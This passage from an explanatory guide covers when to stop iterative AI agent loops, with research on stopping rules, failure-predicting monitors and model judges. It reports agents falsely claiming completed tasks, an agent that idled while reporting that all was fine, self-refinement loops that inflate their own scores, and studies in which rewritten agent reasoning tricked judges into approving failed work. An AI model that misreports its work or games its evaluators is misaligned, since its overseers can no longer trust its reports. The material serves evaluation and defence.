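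Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply this to a model that answers the same prompt repeatedly. All the boxes are then alike and share one reservation value τ, which satisfies

E[max(0, X − τ)] = cost of one answer

In the bus example, another round is worth running only if it is expected to raise the best score by more than 1.5 points. With m = 76 and s = 8, τ is about 80.3, so the run should continue if the best version scores 78. With s = 4, τ is about 76.2, and a run with that same score should already have ended. The table gives the same decisions. Looking more than one round ahead would not change them. The best score never falls, and the expected gain from another round shrinks as that score rises, so if the next round isn't worth running now, no later round will be.

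The argument requires every draw to be independent and to come from the same known distribution, which fits separate answers better than successive revisions. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) model revision as a loop that always keeps the best version and in which the next score may depend on the best score so far. They prove that the same stopping threshold is optimal in every round if a better current version never leads to a worse next one on average, and if the average improvement shrinks as the current score rises.

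Hammar and colleagues fitted their model to data from three language models, each of which revised solutions to 50 programming tasks for ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while costs grew steadily. On 50 other tasks, the fitted threshold balanced quality and cost better than any fixed limit from one to six rounds. However, the proof assumes that the fitted curve is exact, and a program measured quality by running the code. An analyst with one report and a noisy judge has neither an exact curve nor a program that can measure quality.

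### Dependent rounds and late leaps

Even Hammar and colleagues' model assumes that nothing beyond the best score so far helps predict future scores. But if two bus reports both score 78, and one agent has just found a new source of passenger data while the other has rewritten the same paragraph six times, the two reports have different chances of improving in the next round.

When outcomes are related, each round also provides evidence about later rounds. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) describes a version of the rule that recalculates the reservation values after every box. A stopping judge can similarly update m and s after each round. But a round may then be worth running for what it reveals, and the one-round formula leaves out that value. For example, one attempt at a new structure can show whether that structure is worth five more rounds.

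When the distribution is unknown, Kalayci and colleagues start with a high estimate of τ and lower it as they gather evidence, so the loop continues while the estimate is uncertain. Their method generated 15% to 35% fewer answers than generating a fixed number, with the same quality. These were again separate answers to one prompt, so the reduction may not apply to revisions.

Late leaps cause a larger error. The museum website that the agent rebuilt in round ten was a different kind of change from the polishing before it. With m = 76 and s = 4, the normal distribution gives the next version about one chance in 4,300 of scoring 90 or more. Now suppose there is a probability p that the agent throws out the old structure and produces a version worth 92, which would be a gain of 14 points. The expected gain becomes

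(1 − p) × 0.79 + p × 14

This exceeds the 1.5 points needed to justify another round once p, the chance of a leap, reaches about 5.4%. A chance that small is enough to change the decision from "stop" to "continue", and nobody can estimate it from one night's drafts.

A large improvement may also take two rounds. Suppose the first round leaves the report half rebuilt, with a score of 60, and the second has a 40% chance of raising it to 90, which is 12 points above the best version so far. The two rounds cost $6, and their expected gain is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points, worth $9.60. A judge using the one-round rule stops anyway, because the first round has no expected gain by itself. The judge can reduce this error by comparing the cost and expected gain of several rounds together, or by asking for a different approach before it concludes that the work has stopped improving.

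### Finding out why the score is flat

When the expected gain from another round no longer justifies the resources it would use, the report may have little room left to improve, the agent may be stuck, or the measure may no longer detect improvements. Three tests can distinguish these causes if some of the loop's budget has been set aside for them.

The test of the measure comes first because the other tests rely on it. The judge compares the best version with one that is known to be better. For example, the analyst could spend ten minutes clarifying a muddled recommendation and see whether the judge prefers the result. If nobody is available, the program can instead damage a copy, such as by deleting the cost table, and check that the judge prefers the original. This test is easier, because a judge may notice a missing table and still overlook a better argument. AstroReview's reviewer would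 have failed even this easier test, since it approved about half of the damaged abstracts.

For the second test, a new session of the same agent gets the goal and the source folder, but not the old conversation. If the new session soon beats the best version, the old session had stalled because of its conversation history.

Routinely restarting an agent usually works worse than letting it continue. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents. Under the same limit on tokens, continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold. If an agent has used 20,000 of 75,000 tokens, a restart leaves only 55,000 and discards everything the agent has learned about the code. Attempts by the same agent at the same task also tended to end the same way. These restarts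 interrupted agents that were still working, though, and an agent that has stopped improving loses much less by starting over.

The result of a restart also depends on what the new session receives. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, stopped coding runs that seemed likely to fail and started new ones with the same model. The share of solved tasks rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new session could inspect the old session's edits and apply or ignore them, but only to 66.8% when it started from nothing. For the bus report, the fresh agent should therefore get version 14 as optional material, without the conversation that led to it.

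The third test is to use a different model, or to instruct the same agent to abandon the current structure. This can reveal improvements that every session of the original agent would miss.

| What the tests find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does not prefer a version known to be better | The measure cannot register the gain | Repair the measure and score the saved versions again |
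| A fresh session of the same agent beats the best version | The old session was stuck | Continue from the new version |
| Only a different agent or approach beats it | The original agent is stuck | Switch, or stop and report that a better version is possible |
| The measure works, and nothing beats the best version | Little room is left | Stop and return the best version |

The last row needs more than one failed attempt. If a fresh attempt has a 30% chance of beating the best version, three independent attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Even after several failures, the finding applies only to the agents and approaches tested.

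### Predicting that a run will fail

The rules described so far stop a run only after progress fades. In 2026, several research teams tried to recognise a failing run much earlier. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors, using completed coding runs whose final tests had passed or failed. At step 5 and every third step after that, the monitor reads the agent's three most recent actions and their results, and estimates the probability that the run will fail. The program stops the run if that probability crosses a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that it would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set.

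The monitor was tested with two coding agents on two collections of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. Cost per solved task was calculated as the total cost, including monitoring, divided by the number of successful runs that the monitor did not interrupt.

| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
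|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

In the third row, the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. This share was meant to be 5% but was 28% on a different set of tasks, so a threshold calibrated on old projects needs checking on new ones. Cost per solved task understates the loss because it leaves out the value of the solutions that the user never receives.

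Liang and colleagues give a condition for early stopping to pay. Let g be the share of the running cost that it avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the running cost, and r the share of successful runs that it stops by mistake. The new cost per solved task, relative to the old one, is

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is below 1 only if g > m + r. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, monitoring the runs in the second row, ranked failures better than any other judge. Its stops avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but its calls added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, so each solved task cost 34.7% more. On the runs in the first row, the checks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs themselves. StopLoss's checks cost $0.44.

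Other monitors saved more under other conditions. Wang and colleagues' monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens with the target rate for stopping successful runs set at 5%. It stopped too few runs at that setting to test restarts, so the researchers tested them at looser targets. Restarts raised the share of solved tasks by 3 to 4 percentage points for three models at a target of 10%, and by 5.2 points for one of them at 25%. The monitor in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) read the internal activations of small models and saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens in a text-based crafting game, with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs. That method requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial agents don't have.

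Mistaken stops also add up across checks. Ruan and colleagues point out that two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass only 96%. Showing that a monitor has a low error rate also takes a lot of data. If a monitor keeps a share q of successful runs, the chance that it keeps all n successful runs in a test is qⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that q is at least 99%, the monitor has to keep all of 299 successful runs.

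*Continue or Restart?* raises a more basic doubt about what such monitors detect. Srinivasan and colleagues paired recorded successful and failed attempts at the same task and checked whether a monitor gave the successful one the better score. After 20,000 tokens, their monitors did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The monitors could rank tasks by difficulty but could not identify which attempt at a task was going badly. Liang and colleagues' tests mixed different tasks, so their monitor may also partly be detecting hard problems.

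This kind of prediction is of little use for one bus report. The analyst has no archive of completed runs with known outcomes, and a monitor that has learned to recognise hard tasks can't detect whether tonight's attempt has stalled. A company that runs thousands of similar coding jobs has the data and the volume to benefit.

### A loop that returns the best version

The program should save every version and keep a separate pointer to the best one. A version that meets the goal ranks above one that scores higher but doesn't. When the program stops, it returns the best version, the reason for stopping, and a list of unmet requirements.

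Each round can start from the latest version or the best one. Starting from the best keeps damage from building up, but it interrupts any redesign that needs more than one round to show an improvement. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue from its latest version until it has gone a set number of rounds without improvement, and then send it back to the best.

If the agent claims that the goal is impossible, the program should run the plateau tests at once. Accepting the claim unchecked would let the agent quit too easily, and rejecting it automatically would repeat the mistake in Li's trial, where the evaluator rejected a correct claim 14 times.

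In the pseudocode below, `is_better` is the blind comparison in both orders, and `breaks_nothing` checks that the new version still passes every required check that the best one passes. The `diagnose` function runs the three tests and returns the strongest rival version it finds, or the current best if there is none. The program runs these tests only once, using a part of the budget reserved for them. `ROUND_CAP` is the most of the budget that one round and its judging may use. The analyst sets the values of all the names in capitals before the run.

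```
if meets_goal(starting_version):
    return starting_version, "goal met", no unmet requirements

best    = starting_version    # the version to return
mark    = starting_version    # patience measures gains from here
latest  = starting_version    # the next round starts here
quiet   = 0                   # rounds since a worthwhile gain
reserve = TEST_BUDGET         # money kept for the plateau tests
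tested  = false
reason  = "round limit reached"

repeat at most MAX_ROUNDS times:

    if spent() + ROUND_CAP + reserve > MAX_COST or time_is_up():
        reason = "budget spent"
        leave the loop

    latest = run_round(agent, start = latest, limit = ROUND_CAP)
    save(latest)

    if meets_goal(latest):
        best   = latest
        reason = "goal met"
        leave the loop

    if breaks_nothing(latest, best) and is_better(latest, best):
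        best = latest

    if gain(best, mark) >= MIN_GAIN:
        mark  = best
        quiet = 0
    else:
        quiet = quiet + 1

    flat = quiet >= PATIENCE
           and expected_gain(best) * POINT_VALUE < ROUND_COST

    if flat or claims_impossible(latest):
        if tested:
            reason = "no further gain expected"
            leave the loop

        rival, finding = diagnose(best, limit = reserve)
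        tested  = true
        reserve = 0

        if breaks_nothing(rival, best) and is_better(rival, best):
            best = rival
            mark = rival
        else:
            reason = finding
            leave the loop

    if quiet >= PATIENCE or tested just now:
        latest = best         # abandon the unsuccessful branch
        quiet  = 0 if tested just now

return best, reason, unmet_requirements(best)
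```

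## Judges that reward activity instead of results

The loop above depends on the judge to decide whether a version meets the goal and whether it beats the best version so far. Both decisions go wrong if the judge mistakes activity for progress. Suppose that after round 20, the log for the bus report lists 61 edits and 34 opened documents and ends with "all figures verified". All of that could be true even if a councillor still couldn't find out from the report what the extension would cost.

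The edits, opened documents and closing message are activity signals, meaning evidence that the agent did something. A result signal is evidence about the state of the work.

| Project | Activity signals | Result signals |
|---|---|---|
| Bus report | Edits, documents opened, a claim that the figures are right | A fresh reader's answers to set questions, checked against the source folder |
| Council website | Pages changed, tests written | Hidden questions that a simulated resident can answer from the site |
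| Software | Lines, commits, tasks closed | A clean build and held-out tests |
| Customer's refund | "Your refund has been processed" | A refund in the payment database |

### How activity causes both errors

A judge that rewards activity can stop a project too early if it looks at total activity, or too late if it looks at activity in the latest round.

The total only grows. As a crude model, suppose a judge's impression of the report is

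impression = quality + 0.1 × number of rounds

with a pass mark of 8. If the quality stays at 6, the judge approves the report after round 20, although nothing has improved since round 1. No judge uses this formula, but any judge that reads a lengthening work log and gives it some weight will drift in the same direction.

Activity in the latest round rarely falls to zero, because an agent that has to revise will change something and a model that has to criticise will find something. If an evaluator finds five faults every round and the agent fixes them all, the record after 20 rounds shows 100 faults fixed and five new ones open. A judge that takes this for steady progress with work left to do will continue the project, even though the faults may have shrunk from a missing cost table in round 1 to a preference about commas in round 20. The judge should assess how much the open faults would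 matter to a councillor, because the number of faults is almost no guide to whether the project is still improving.

A loop can stay active without changing the work. *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* describes an agent that ran a hackathon project, waking at intervals to continue building. After a good start, it began using each interval to check for replies and poll results, then report that everything was fine. This continued until its owner asked what it had achieved, and it admitted that it had not done much. This is one person's anecdote, but a guard like Claude Code's, which looks for turns without tool use, would probably have missed the problem, because checking for replies uses a tool.

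### False claims of success

An agent's claim that it has finished is the activity signal most likely to end a run. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used two sets of recorded runs to study how often these claims are false and whether judges detect the false ones.

The first set contained 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agents came from eight model families. A program compared the final state of each simulated system with the state the task required. The states matched in 8,146 runs and differed in 1,730.

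To find which failures the agents had presented as successes, Advani searched their closing messages for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5%.

The second set came from AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. At the end, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, and separate tests check what changed in the apps. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, since the other two always wrote "success" when they finished. The agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

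These percentages are shares of failed runs, but a stopping judge should be designed around the share of success claims that are false. On tau2-bench, that share was about 7% (616 of 8,762), assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success. On AppWorld, agents using the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. The AppWorld agents ran on old models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so that figure is a poor guide to current agents.

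The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. On tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

### Why the judges missed them

Advani gave tau2-bench runs to five model judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s is the judge's suspicion that a run failed, then

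AUROC = P(s(false success) > s(true success)) + ½ P(the two are equal)

It is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Judge | Full run | Closing message removed | Full run plus the task's official requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
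| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Advani also tried giving the judges a checklist, asking them to go through the run turn by turn, and removing everything the agent had said. No combination of these changes exceeded 0.65.

The judges seem to have relied on confident closing messages. Three of them gave failed runs a suspicion score 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed completion. Some difference is reasonable, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. But a judge that stops work based on the closing message will approve agents that falsely claim to have finished.

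The official requirements improved the best judge, Sonnet, though not by enough to make it reliable. Its score with the closing message was 0.576 without the requirements and 0.632 with them. Advani concludes from the last column of the table that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, but this relies on comparing 0.632 with 0.640, Sonnet's score when it saw neither the requirements nor the closing message. That comparison combines the effect of the requirements with the effect of the closing message.

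The AppWorld test shows less than its headline score of 0.54 suggests. The judges saw only a list of calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, without the data that came back. All 200 runs had failed, and half of them had claimed success. A judge that correctly called every run a failure, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. Sonnet's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more worrying, because they mean that it usually rated the false successes as more likely to have succeeded than the honest failures. Advani attributes this to judges treating long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion, but gives no figure for the size of that effect.

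Much simpler programs did better. They counted words and pairs of words in each run, gave more weight to rare ones, and learned from labelled examples which patterns went with false success. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data. On AppWorld, a similar program that counted calls scored 0.95, but it had learned to tell false successes from honest failures, which a stopping judge can do by reading the status field.

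Advani's most striking comparison doesn't hold up. With 10% of runs flagged for human review, the word-counting program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the share of flags that were correct (precision) was 50% for the program and 58% for the judge, and

share of false successes in the test set = precision × share flagged / share found

This gives a false-success share of about 7% for the program's test set and 45% for the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, so the AUROC scores, 0.83 for the program and 0.64 for the judge, compare the two more fairly.

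The program also learned from labelled examples, which the judges did not have. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.67 or slightly higher, depending on the version. A company that handles thousands of similar requests could use such a program to choose runs for a person to check, but the analyst with one bus report has nothing to train it on. All five judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest, Sonnet 4.5, did best, so current models might do better. The five judges also couldn't open the database, which would have settled most cases.

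### The same actions with a different story

Advani's runs differed in many ways besides their closing messages. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of the agent's account of its work. The researchers took 800 recorded runs by web agents, covering 659 tasks such as booking a room or finding a product. They kept every action and screenshot and had a model rewrite only the reasoning the agent had written at each step, so any change in a judge's verdict must come from the reasoning.

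In one run, the agent had to book a stay from March 30 but clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called this a failure. After the reasoning was rewritten to state that the agent had selected the right date, the same judge approved the run, although the click on March 31 was still in the record.

The study tested nine judges. Its main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge approves. Invented progress raised this rate the most. For GPT-4o, it added 27 points, taking the rate from about 29% to 56%. Rewrites that only made the reasoning sound more confident added 5 to 10 points. The more robust judges were also affected. For o4-mini, invented excuses about the website added 7.5 points, taking the rate from about 6% to 14%.

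A stopping judge gives a verdict after every round, so even the smaller increase matters. If the verdicts were independent, a judge that wrongly approves unfinished work 6% of the time would have a 46% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. At 14%, the chance would be 78%. Real verdicts on successive drafts are related, which lowers both figures, but the agent still gets many chances to receive a lenient verdict.

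The researchers tested several defences:

- A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For another judge, Pixtral 12B, it fell only from 36 to 32.
- A list of key requirements helped some judges, but less consistently.
- Taking a majority vote of 32 verdicts instead of 4 reduced GPT-4o's relative increase under invented progress from about 93% to 84%, at eight times the price.
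- More time to reason helped Claude Sonnet 4 up to a point, with smaller or no gains from larger budgets.

Adding the warning and removing the reasoning also made judges reject more real successes. In many cases, the share they recognised fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such defences mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling success from failure. Some extra strictness is useful in an overnight run, because a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection. But if the judge rejects everything, the run stops only when the budget runs out.

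The experiment measures how judges respond to misleading reasoning, not how often agents produce it unprompted. In a smaller test, the researchers told one of two otherwise identical agents to sound confident and play down problems. On 50 tasks, the two had nearly the same true success rate, yet judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by about 20 points. An ordinary instruction to "be positive" could have a similar effect, even if nobody intended to deceive the judge.

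### Scores that rise without the work improving

A judge's verdicts can also become misleading over repeated rounds. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with college application essays. One model played both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and criticised it, the author rewrote it, and the cycle repeated five times. The researchers started with 23 essays written by people and ran the cycle in four versions, which differed in what each role could remember.

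Three human readers then scored each version using the same criteria as the judge. No reader saw two versions of the same essay from one run, so nobody could reward a version for having changed. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Readers also saw continued improvement in grammar and punctuation, but the judge would have kept the loop running while ideas and style stayed the same or got worse.

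When the same model read each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores were close to the human readers' scores, so the inflation came mostly from the shared history. When the author and judge were given different numbers of past rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per arrangement, the test could have missed a real gap. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5.

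Both models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is only of historical interest. Later experiments have found the same pattern with other kinds of work. In SpecBench's study of code for graphics processors, the gap between measured and realistic success widened as the agents took more steps. In Iacob and colleagues' search, the fixed reviewer ended up accepting every paper. Pan and colleagues had human readers rate successive drafts, but neither of these later studies did.

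### Cursor's browser

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI code editor company Cursor, described a project that used hundreds of agents. "Planner" agents created tasks, "worker" agents carried them out, and a judge decided after every cycle whether the agents should continue. In an earlier design without planners and workers, the agents had avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so they worked for long periods without progress.

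The agents' biggest task was to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reported that they ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The announcement included a video of the browser but no build instructions and no criteria for the judge's verdicts. According to the announcement, agents "occasionally run for far too long". Lin did report a result for another project, a video renderer that was 25 times faster and that Cursor had merged into its product.

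Two days later, a developer tried to build the browser. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that 34 errors stopped the code from compiling, that automatic checks were failing, and that none of the last 100 commits (saved changes) compiled cleanly.

The outcome was different on January 19, after Cursor had added instructions. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he built the browser on a Mac and opened Google's home page and his own site. Both pages were legible and looked mostly right, with obvious faults such as a huge plus icon near the search button.

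*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview published four days later, helps reconcile the two tests. Lin explained that the agents could save code with small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed thousands of agents down. Other agents usually fixed the errors within a few commits, and the error rate stayed stable. Lin later put the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour, and at that rate 100 commits cover only six minutes. The browser may therefore have worked at other times, despite the failed search. But a judge can't simply take whatever code exists when a cycle ends, because it needs a version that builds, which someone or something has to find or make.

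Such a judge would have learned very little from the number of lines of code, because the project had over a million both when the build failed and when it succeeded. The count also depended on what people included. In *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, Buntz (2026) reports that Cursor's chief operating officer spoke of 1.3 million lines, but Buntz found 3.16 million when counting third-party code, test material and the agents' notes. Buntz also quotes Lin's estimate that the code was "like 99% compilable". That is a remarkable result for research on coordinating agents, but users can't run the program until someone fixes the rest.

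More code can also count against a project. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees. The company sells the software behind that rating, so it has an interest in such findings, but a maintainer of the Servo browser engine, quoted by Buntz, also severely criticised the design.

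Cursor never presented the browser as a finished product. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works", and Lin told Willison that the purpose was to study the agents. The project does not prove that the judge rewarded activity, because Cursor has not described what the judge examined. The public record does show that a week of running and a million lines of code were poor evidence of whether the browser worked, which one build command could test.

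Lin (2026) concedes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor's browser "fell far short of polished software". In its next large test, Cursor measured results. Old and new versions of the agent system had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, and Cursor scored them on a held-out set of database queries. With the model Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% after four hours. The old one got out of control, and Cursor had to pause it within two hours. These are the company's own results, but a stopping judge could use the share of held-out tests passed because it measures the product.

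### Keeping activity out of the verdict

The simplest precaution is for the judge to record a provisional verdict on the work before reading the agent's account, as with the inspecting judge of the council's website. The account may point to evidence the judge overlooked, but the judge should change a "no" to a "yes" only after finding that evidence in the work. Discarding the account altogether would be a mistake. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the reasoning made o4-mini recognise about 13 points fewer real successes, probably because bare actions are hard to interpret. Removing only the closing message slightly improved four of Advani's five judges. Neither study tested this order of reading, which requires a second pass and is therefore best kept for versions that might end the run.

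The blind comparison of two versions already hides the round number. A judge that checks a version against the goal shouldn't see it either, or the hours worked, the number of edits or the list of faults already fixed. Pan and colleagues' results support this, since the judgments made without the history stayed close to those of human readers. Forecasting a plateau still requires some of these numbers, but the program that runs the loop can keep them and apply the patience rule. A judge without any history may also raise objections that the analyst has already rejected, and the agent could spend the night reversing its own decisions. The analyst can prevent this by adding her decisions to the goal, without saying how much work led to them.

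When a claim is about something outside the text, the judge should require a record that the agent doesn't control. AppWorld's status field is in a database, but it is still only a claim because the agent fills it in. A payment log or a test run on another machine is better evidence, and evidence-carrying termination applies the same idea to figures in a report. Advani found some indirect support in tau2-bench. False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the retailer, where only the agent could change the system, but 3% for the telecom company, where a simulated customer could also check the result. With only one such company and 15 false successes, other differences between the tasks may explain the gap. Most of the work is in setting up the record, which is worthwhile for a service that runs every day but may not be for a single report.

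The analyst can also test her judge during the run by inserting rounds that make many changes without improving the report. A separate agent takes the best version of the bus report, rephrases most sentences and reorders paragraphs, while keeping every fact and argument. It then writes a long, accurate log of its work. If the judge reports a gain, it is rewarding change. If it approves a version it had rejected before, it may be treating the activity as evidence that the goal is met. *Gaming the Judge* used the same principle by keeping the actions fixed and varying the account of them.

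These planted versions must be kept separate from the agent's own work, or a bad judge will adopt one as the best so far. Each requires a rewrite and at least one extra judgment. Someone also has to check that the rewrite is no better, because rephrasing can clarify a muddled recommendation. It is also useful to plant a few versions with a small real improvement, such as one that corrects a single wrong figure in the yearly cost and changes nothing else, because otherwise a judge that never reports a gain would pass. One or two planted rounds in a night can reveal that a judge rewards changes that improve nothing, but estimating how often it does so takes many more, scored on recorded runs.

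## Testing a stopping judge on recorded runs

If a judge ends the bus report at round 9, nobody finds out what round 10 would have produced. In a recorded run, the agent has already worked through, say, 30 rounds without being stopped, and every version is saved. A program can then replay the run, giving the judge each round in order until it outputs "stop", and compare the version the judge returns with all the later ones. The program can test ten stopping rules on the same recording. Because they all receive identical drafts, any difference in their results comes from the rules and not from the agent's luck.

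### How to record and replay

1. Collect projects like the ones the judge will decide on, including some that went badly.
2. Run the agent on each with the judge switched off, well past the round where it would probably stop. Save every version and the cost of every round.
3. Score every version with a reference that the judge never uses, such as held-out tests or readers' scores.
4. Choose thresholds and patience on some of the runs, and test them on the others.
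5. Replay each rule, showing it only what it would have had by that round.
6. Report each rule's regret, premature stops, late stops and total cost, including the judge's own calls.

The judge has to be off during recording. Otherwise each recording ends where the judge stopped the run, and no one can tell whether it stopped too early. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded agents that repair their own solutions, and triggered a repair in every round regardless of the checking model's verdict on the current solution. A recording that is too short can also hide a premature stop. Rajasekaran's museum website changed completely in round ten, so a recording that ended at round nine would have given a regret of zero to a judge that stopped there.

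If the judge also supplies the reference scores, the test counts its mistakes as successes. A judge that gives higher scores to confident prose will stop the run at the most confident draft, and the reference scores will also rank that draft best.

Wu and colleagues handled step 4 by dividing their cases into five groups and setting the rule for each group from the other four, so no case helped set the rule applied to it. An analyst with only a dozen recorded runs can do the same.

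A dozen recordings are too few to show that premature stops are rare, though. By the calculation given earlier for failure monitors, it takes 59 runs without a premature stop to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. Thirty rounds of work on one report count as one run, because successive drafts resemble each other.

Another useful check is whether a rule stops in the same round when its data are redrawn. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) compared four stopping rules on six 15-round runs in which language models trained themselves. For one of the rules, the researchers redrew each round's data 1,000 times at each of four sample sizes and counted how often the rule stopped in the same round. For the bus report, the program could redraw the judge's readings of each draft. If the stopping round varies between 6 and 19, a good result on the original readings was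 partly luck.

### One run under four rules

Suppose the reference gives the eight versions of a short run these scores:

50, 62, 70, 74, 73, 75, 71, 68

Suppose also that the judge's own readings agree with them. A rule with a patience of 1 stops after round 5, the first round without an improvement, and returns version 4, for a regret of 75 − 74 = 1. A rule with a patience of 2 continues past round 5, reaches the 75 in round 6, and stops after round 8, the second round in a row without an improvement, for a regret of 0. A loop that runs all eight rounds and returns the latest file, which scores 68, has a regret of 7.

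Regret doesn't include the cost of the search. At the earlier prices of $3 a round and $2 a point, the best place to stop was round 4, where the report was worth $148 and had cost $12, for a net value of $136. The last column shows how far each rule fell short of that net value.

| Rule | Stops after round | Score returned | Regret | Cost | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of three rounds | 3 | 70 | 5 | $9 | $5 |
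| Patience of 1 | 5 | 74 | 1 | $15 | $3 |
| Patience of 2 | 8 | 75 | 0 | $24 | $10 |
| Eight rounds, latest version | 8 | 68 | 7 | $24 | $24 |

The rule with no regret comes third, because it spent $9 more than patience 1 to gain one point worth $2.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove a useful fact about this kind of loss. They studied how many software tools to give an agent from a ranked list, which is also a decision to stop or go on. The total loss equals the sum of what was at stake in each wrong decision:

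value lost = Σ |value of stopping now − best value from going on|

where the sum covers only the decisions that were wrong. Patience 2 went on when it should have stopped after rounds 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the amounts at stake were $3, $1, $3 and $3, which add up to the $10 in the table. The breakdown shows which decisions were expensive. A judge can be wrong in many rounds where almost nothing was at stake and still be a better choice than one that is wrong once, at the round before a large gain.

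A rule can also lose quality by stopping before the best version appears, or by returning a different version when it already has the best one. Patience 1 lost its one point by stopping early, while the loop that returned the latest file lost all seven of its points by returning the wrong version. More patience would help with early stopping, but choosing the right version requires a better way to compare them.

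One run isn't enough to choose between the two patience rules. If version 6 had scored 85 instead of 75, patience 1 would have lost $19 and patience 2 only $6. The analyst needs the average over many runs and should also look at the worst runs.

### What counts as premature or late

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give formal definitions of both errors, as part of a system that finds the cause of agents' failures. In plain notation, they are:

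premature termination = the last output does not meet the end requirements

termination miss = a final answer exists, and the agent keeps acting after it

These definitions work well for an agent that answers a question once, but they need adjusting for a loop that revises its work. Under the first definition, a judge that correctly stops a stuck agent has stopped prematurely, because the goal is unmet. Under the second, every round after the first could count as a miss, because every saved draft of the bus report is a possible final answer.

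With reference scores for the whole run, a program can instead apply the earlier definitions of premature and late stops by checking whether any later stretch of rounds was worth running. If the goal in the eight-round run was a score of 80, the three-round limit stopped prematurely, patience 1 stopped one round late, and patience 2 stopped four rounds late.

Both labels depend on hindsight. A judge that stops when the next round has a 3% chance of a leap has made a sensible decision, even if the recording shows that the leap occurred. Evaluators should therefore judge a stopping rule by its rate of premature stops over many runs rather than by the result of any single run.

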